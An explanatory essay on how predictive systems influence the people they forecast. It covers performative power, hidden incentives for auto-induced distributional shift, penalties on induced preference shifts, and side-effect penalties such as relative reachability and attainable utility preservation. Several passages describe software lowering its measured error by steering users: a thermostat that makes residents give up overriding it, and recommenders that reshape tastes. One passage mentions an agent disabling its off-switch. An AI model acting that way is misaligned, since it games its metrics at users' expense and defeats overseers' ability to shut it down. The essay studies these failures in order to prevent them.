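Regulators and researchers usually can't change a company's algorithm for a day. They can still try to measure how strongly it influences people. In 2022, Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure called "performative power". It is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a company could cause by choosing among a given set of actions:

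P = max over f of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what the same person would do if the company took action f, and "dist" measures the difference between them. The sum covers all N people.

For a navigation app, the action could be recommending a different motorway, and the difference could be 1 if a driver changes road and 0 otherwise. If 60% of drivers use the app and 70% of those follow the new recommendation, the app's power over route choice is 0.42. This figure measures influence, not harm, since the new route could be better or worse for the drivers. Google's experiment does not show the maximum power of its app, because the company deliberately altered few trips.

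A company's power also affects how much feedback to expect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that predictions may have no effect on outcomes when the organisation making them lacks economic power. For example, a small trip planner whose advice few people follow will probably have little effect on crowding.

Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Hardt applied the idea to online search in *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024). Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of the search results they were shown and recorded their clicks. This imitated a change in the search engine's ranking without the company's help. The researchers compared clicks on different arrangements to estimate how much traffic a search engine can move from one website to another by reordering its results.

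This works for search because one person's results have little immediate effect on what another person clicks. A similar tool on a few hundred phones could measure how many drivers accept a different route, but not what happens to traffic when everyone gets that route. Volunteers may also be unusual users, and they know they are in a study.

To detect effects on shared roads or cables, outsiders need data such as traffic counts or transformer loads. These data are much more informative if the company publishes when it changed its policy. For example, in a switchback experiment, a company alternates between its usual policy and a new one. A city that knew which days used the new policy could compare its own traffic counts on those days with counts on other days. It could then check the company's results and look for effects on residential streets that the company had not studied.

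### Which method to use

The best method depends on what an operator can change and on whether people share capacity. A railway could begin by storing every forecast it displays, then add a little noise to the forecasts to learn how passengers respond. It would have to switch the display on and off for a whole line to find out whether the display reduces crowding overall. Where users can override a controller, the number of overrides can serve as an early warning.

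| Method | Access needed | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring forecast errors | Forecasts and outcomes | A loss of accuracy, whatever the cause | Feedback that keeps forecasts accurate |
| Analysing stored forecasts | The features, forecast and outcome for each case | Responses to forecasts that varied randomly or changed at a cutoff | Responses to forecasts unlike those in the records |
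| Adding noise | Control over published forecasts | Quick responses, including through unknown routes | Slow changes in habits, and responses to a change for everyone |
| Checkerboard test | Permission to make wrong predictions on purpose | Predictions that change which cases arrive later | Weak feedback, rare outcomes and systems at a stable point |
| Randomising individual users | Control over each user's version | Whether users follow advice | Effects on untreated users |
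| Switchback experiment | Control over a whole city or network | The total short-term effect, including on people who don't use the system | Slow effects, and individual losses hidden by averages |
| Browser extension | Volunteers, but no help from the company | How strongly a platform steers individual choices | Congestion and other effects between users |

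## Making a system account for its own influence on people

Once an operator knows how people respond to its system, it must decide whether the software should use that knowledge. A predictive controller that ignores its influence on people can cause traffic swings, rebound peaks and distorted records. Accounting for that influence can prevent these problems, but it also allows the controller to improve its results by making people easier to predict, whether or not that is good for them.

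Suppose a thermostat forecasts the temperature a resident will want each evening and sets it in advance. The resident wants 19°C on half of evenings and 23°C on the other half. The operator measures the average difference between the thermostat's setting and the temperature the resident chooses, counting the difference as zero on any evening when the resident leaves the setting alone. The table compares three versions of the software.

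| Version | What the resident does | Recorded error | Difference from the temperature the resident wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets 21°C and keeps any override until morning | Overrides every evening | 2 degrees | None after the override |
| 2. Predicts 19°C or 23°C from the resident's calendar and is right three times out of four | Overrides one evening in four | 1 degree | None after the override |
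| 3. Sets 21°C and cancels any override after 20 minutes | Gives up, and overrides only one evening in ten | 0.2 degrees | 2 degrees almost all the time |

The third version has the lowest error but is the worst for the resident. This can happen without anyone intending it. An engineer might have added the 20-minute limit to save energy, and the operator might then have kept that version because its forecasts seemed so good.

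### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of reducing a forecast's loss. If φ is the current model and θ a new one, the performative risk of the new model is

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data D. The first term is the new model's loss on people's current behaviour, and reducing it is called learning. The bracket is the change in loss that occurs because people behave differently under the new model, and reducing it is called steering.

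If version 1 is the current thermostat, version 2 reduces the first term from 2 degrees to 1 and leaves the bracket at zero. Version 3 still sets 21°C, so its first term stays at 2 degrees, but its bracket is −1.8. The operator's error figure is the sum of the first term and the bracket, so it doesn't show which of them changed.

Steering people can be harmless or useful. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) examines software whose reward depends on what its users do, and distinguishes trading, nudging, deception and coercion. A utility that pays residents to accept a warmer room in summer is trading with them, and one that sets a warm default they can easily change is nudging them. Showing them a false room temperature would be deception, and preventing them from overriding the setting comes close to coercion.

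### How the choice of training procedure matters

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that training software only on its immediate results can fail to stop it from changing people's later behaviour. This safeguard is meant to remove any reward for such changes.

"Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and so prevents some of the crashes it predicts.

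Software has an incentive to cause a shift if doing so would improve its measured performance. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive "hidden" if the training procedure would not lead the software to act on it, even with unlimited data and capacity, and "revealed" otherwise. Changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even if the performance measure stays the same.

Two small "unit tests" demonstrated this. In the first, a program predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round.

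If both numbers have a variance of 1, a program that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 1 for each number, or 2 in total. If it instead predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the first number, its error on that number rises to about 1.25, but its error on the second falls to zero. The program then fails the test because it has reduced its total error by making the task easier.

Programs with ordinary training passed. This training adjusts the predictions after each round to reduce that round's error. Moving a prediction from 0 towards 0.5 increases the current error, and the training never links the later reduction in error to the prediction that caused it.

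Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with duplicates of the best 20%. A copy that happens to predict more than 0.5 soon has lower error than the others, so the procedure duplicates it. Programs often failed when the population was large, and shorter intervals between replacements made failure more likely.

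In the second test, a program can take an action that lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. The designers want the program to base its choice only on the current round, so it should not take the action. Programs trained in the ordinary way again passed, but those trained with population-based training often failed.

A simpler learning method sometimes failed the second test even without selection among copies. The program usually repeated its last action, so when it took the action that reduced its immediate reward, it was often also receiving the benefit of having taken that action one round earlier. This made the action look better than it was. The program failed in 10 of 30 runs when the researchers gave it an invented memory and a favourable first round, and it always passed without them.

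Companies can make the same kind of selection by hand. If an operator tries several thermostat versions for a winter and keeps the one with the fewest overrides, the operator will favour a version that makes residents give up on overriding it. This can happen even if the engineers trained every version to predict only the next evening.

### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues propose "context swapping", which rotates the programs through separate copies of the environment so that each one moves on before it can benefit from a change it has caused. For thermostats, the operator would switch each home to a different version every night. If version 3 discouraged a resident from overriding the thermostat, the resulting low error would count toward whichever version ran there next.

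In both unit tests, swapping reduced failures nearly to the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten programs in which some were replaced after every round. There, up to 20% of the time, programs still chose the action that lowered their immediate reward.

Swapping did not work in a more complicated simulation of a news service with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. Population-based training made the service's predictions accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Swapping had no significant effect on how far or how fast the users changed.

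The researchers think the method is unsuited to this case because the copies of the service become less alike over time, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. Thermostats would have this problem from the start, since every household is different.

Swapping removes the advantage of influencing people, but some influence can remain. A resident who gets version 3 every third night may still stop overriding the system. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that software can cause a shift without any incentive to do so. They built people's responses into the news simulation, so it shows that selection can amplify such shifts, but not how often this happens in real services.

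### Penalising changes in preferences

Another approach is to predict how a system would change people and include that change in its objective. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for software that selects items such as videos or news articles.

Researchers first train a model on records of what users were shown and what they chose. The model estimates a user's current preferences and predicts their next choice from those preferences using an assumed rule. The researchers can then simulate a new recommender before any real user encounters it. The recommender offers a list, the simulated user picks an item, the model updates its estimate, and the cycle repeats.

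Finally, they compare the simulated changes with two "safe shifts", changes in preferences that they trust not to be particularly harmful. In the first, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the second, preferences change as they would if all recommendations were random, which approximates having no recommender.

One proposed objective for recommender systems adds up three ratings of the items users choose, based on their preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. A recommender that changes people's tastes and then satisfies the new ones scores well on the first rating but badly on the other two.

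The table shows the results with simulated users. The short-term recommenders maximise the score of the next choice. The long-term recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions lead to the highest total reward over time.

| Preferences used for the rating | Short-term, original objective | Long-term, original objective | Short-term, new objective | Long-term, new objective |
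|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement with the original objective, but the items users chose would have had no value to them judged by their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences chose less randomly and were therefore easier to satisfy. The recommender moved users towards those preferences, much as version 3 of the thermostat makes its resident more predictable.

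The new objective reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%. The paper describes this reduction as slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might consider it large. The higher total is not independent evidence that users were better off, because the researchers trained the recommender to maximise it.

A real operator can't observe preferences and would have to rely on the model's estimates. Carroll and colleagues tested this by training long-term recommenders entirely on simulated choices from their learned model. The model estimated a total of 7.17 for the original objective, when the true figure was 3.36, and 15.15 for the new objective, when the true figure was 15.52. The estimates ranked the two correctly but more than doubled the total for the recommender that changed users most.

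Another weak point is the assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. In the researchers' tests, the method's estimates held up fairly well when this rule was somewhat wrong, and errors in predicting choices were a good sign that it was wrong. That check could fail for the thermostat. Suppose its model uses the rule that residents override whenever they are uncomfortable. When a resident gives up on overriding, the rule implies that they have come to like 21°C, and the model then predicts the absence of overrides almost perfectly.

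### Who decides which changes are safe

In Carroll and colleagues' method, designers choose which shifts to treat as safe and how much weight each one gets. The researchers weighted all three ratings equally, which is a value judgement, and they present their measures as preliminary.

Initial preferences are a poor standard on their own, because people often have good reasons to change them. A family with a new baby may want a warmer home, and a penalty for departing from last year's habits would make the thermostat slow to adapt. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed.

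Ideally, the researchers would compare users with people who knew all the available content and could freely decide how their preferences developed. No such people exist, so the researchers use random recommendations instead. But these also influence people. If most of a news service's articles are about crime, a random selection will be mostly about crime.

A random setting or route would make little sense as a standard for judging a thermostat or a navigation app. The operator could instead compare the system's users with similar people who don't have it. If residents with automatic control stop adjusting their heating while residents of similar homes without it continue, the operator should find out why.

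An operator has an interest in which of a system's effects on people are considered safe. A utility that wants to reduce demand could declare it safe for residents to get used to warmer rooms in summer. Residents can judge this better, and the utility could ask them from time to time what temperature they would like and why they no longer change the setting.

### Penalties for side effects in general

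The method for recommenders requires designers to know which kind of change they are worried about. Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups looked for penalties that would discourage side effects without designers having to list them. They tested reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn to choose actions, mostly in "gridworlds", simulated worlds of a few squares.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. An agent that takes action a in state s receives

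r(s, a) − β × d(s′, b).

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is the state of the world after the action, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s′ differs from b, and β is the weight of the penalty. A moderate β makes an agent go around a vase even if it could save a few seconds by knocking it over, but the same β still lets it break eggs when its task is to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger.

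Krakovna and colleagues propose "relative reachability" for d. It averages, over all possible states of the world, the reduction in how easily the agent can reach each one. If an action makes 30 of 100 otherwise reachable states permanently unreachable and leaves the others as easy to reach as before, the penalty is at most 0.3. Some earlier measures depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so they penalized breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one.

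*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) bases its penalty on goals instead of states. The penalty, called attainable utility preservation, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Because many goals depend on the same things, the set doesn't have to include the goal that the designers forgot. In one gridworld, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

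This penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that is switched off, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage disabling the switch. Similarly, a thermostat that became able to block overrides could incur this penalty, but not a penalty based only on losses.

### What to compare with

The choice of baseline can create new problems. The table shows how three baselines failed in the gridworlds and what could happen with a thermostat.

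| Baseline | Failure in a gridworld | Possible failure with a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| The world when the agent started | The agent takes a dish off a conveyor belt to prevent a diner from eating it | It resists a change in habits that residents would have made anyway |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back to break | It collects a reward for saving energy in the evening, then wastes the same amount at night |
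| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent puts a vase on the belt without a penalty, because the vase breaks later | It overlooks residents who gradually give up, because today's baseline already includes yesterday's effect |

Researchers can improve the third baseline by simulating what would happen after the action and after doing nothing. With these simulations, relative reachability and attainable utility both avoided the failures that Krakovna and colleagues tested for. Turner and colleagues' version without them failed the off-switch test because the shutdown it prevented was two steps away.

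Researchers know how a gridworld will change after each action. But to simulate a resident's habits over the next six months, an operator would need to know how people respond to the thermostat over that time.

Relative reachability and attainable utility also measure only what the agent itself can do. After residents have stopped overriding the thermostat, it can still reach every temperature it could reach before, so neither measure necessarily registers a loss, even though the residents have lost something.

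### Counting what other people can achieve

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, include other people's interests directly. In one version, the agent's reward is

α₁r₁ + α₂E[r₂] + α₃E[r₃] + …

where r₁ is its own original reward, E[r₂] and E[r₃] are the rewards it expects others to receive, and the α's are weights that the designers choose.

In the shared-resource example, two agents each need the only key to a factory. Every step carries a one-point penalty, and the second agent loses 100 points if it cannot finish its task. The first agent's own reward has a weight of 1, and the table shows how that agent behaves for different values of α₂.

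| Weight of the second agent, α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's points | Second agent's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent returns the key, it loses one point and saves the second agent 90 points. Returning the key is therefore worthwhile if 90α₂ is greater than 1, where α₂ is the weight the first agent gives to the second agent's points. Even a very small weight prevents most of the harm. If the first agent also waits, it loses another eight points and saves the second agent eight, so it waits only if it gives the second agent's points more weight than its own.

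The result depends on the agent's beliefs about others. If both weights are 1 but the agent assigns only a 1% probability to anybody else needing the key, returning it has an expected benefit of 0.9 points and loses the agent one point, so the agent keeps it. If somebody does need the key, that person loses 90 points. The researchers suggest learning about others' interests from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they leave open how to do this realistically. Observation alone would not reveal the interests of a resident who has stopped overriding the system.

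Choosing the weights is difficult too, because different people's gains and losses have no common scale. In another of the paper's examples, agents can reach an exit fastest by walking through somebody's garden. If the garden's owner has a weight of 1, the first agent walks around it, but if the weight is 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route as well. A city that weighted the residents of one street too heavily could force everyone else to take long detours.

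The method also assumes that the other agents follow fixed rules while the first agent learns, but people adapt to a predictive controller. For instance, if a charging scheduler always made room for late arrivals, more drivers might arrive late, and the scheduler's estimate of their needs would become outdated.

All these experiments used gridworlds. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that a later version of attainable utility preservation also worked well in SafeLife, a more complicated simulated environment. SafeLife is still much simpler than a city's traffic or a utility's customer base, where designers can't look up people's goals and reactions.

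### Setting the strength of the penalty

In most of this work, designers choose the weight of the penalty by hand. If it is too small, side effects return, and if it is too large, the system does nothing useful. In the gridworlds used by Turner and colleagues, agents with a weight above 1 never reached the goal, because reaching it would have ended their ability to do anything else.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a May 2026 preprint, adjusts the weight while the system runs. It extends attainable utility preservation to any scoring function and gives long-run guarantees on how often undesirable outcomes occur.

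A simple version of such a rule shows how a guarantee is possible. Suppose an operator raises the weight by 0.99 after every bad outcome and lowers it by 0.01 after every acceptable one. The weight can remain steady only if 1% of outcomes are bad. If bad outcomes are more common than that, the weight keeps rising and the system becomes more cautious.

A rule like this controls only the bad outcomes that the operator records. If a thermostat company counted overrides as bad outcomes, version 3 would trigger the fewest penalty increases, and the rule would make it less cautious as its resident gave up on overriding it. The company would need a measure that doesn't depend on overrides, such as regularly asking residents whether they are comfortable.
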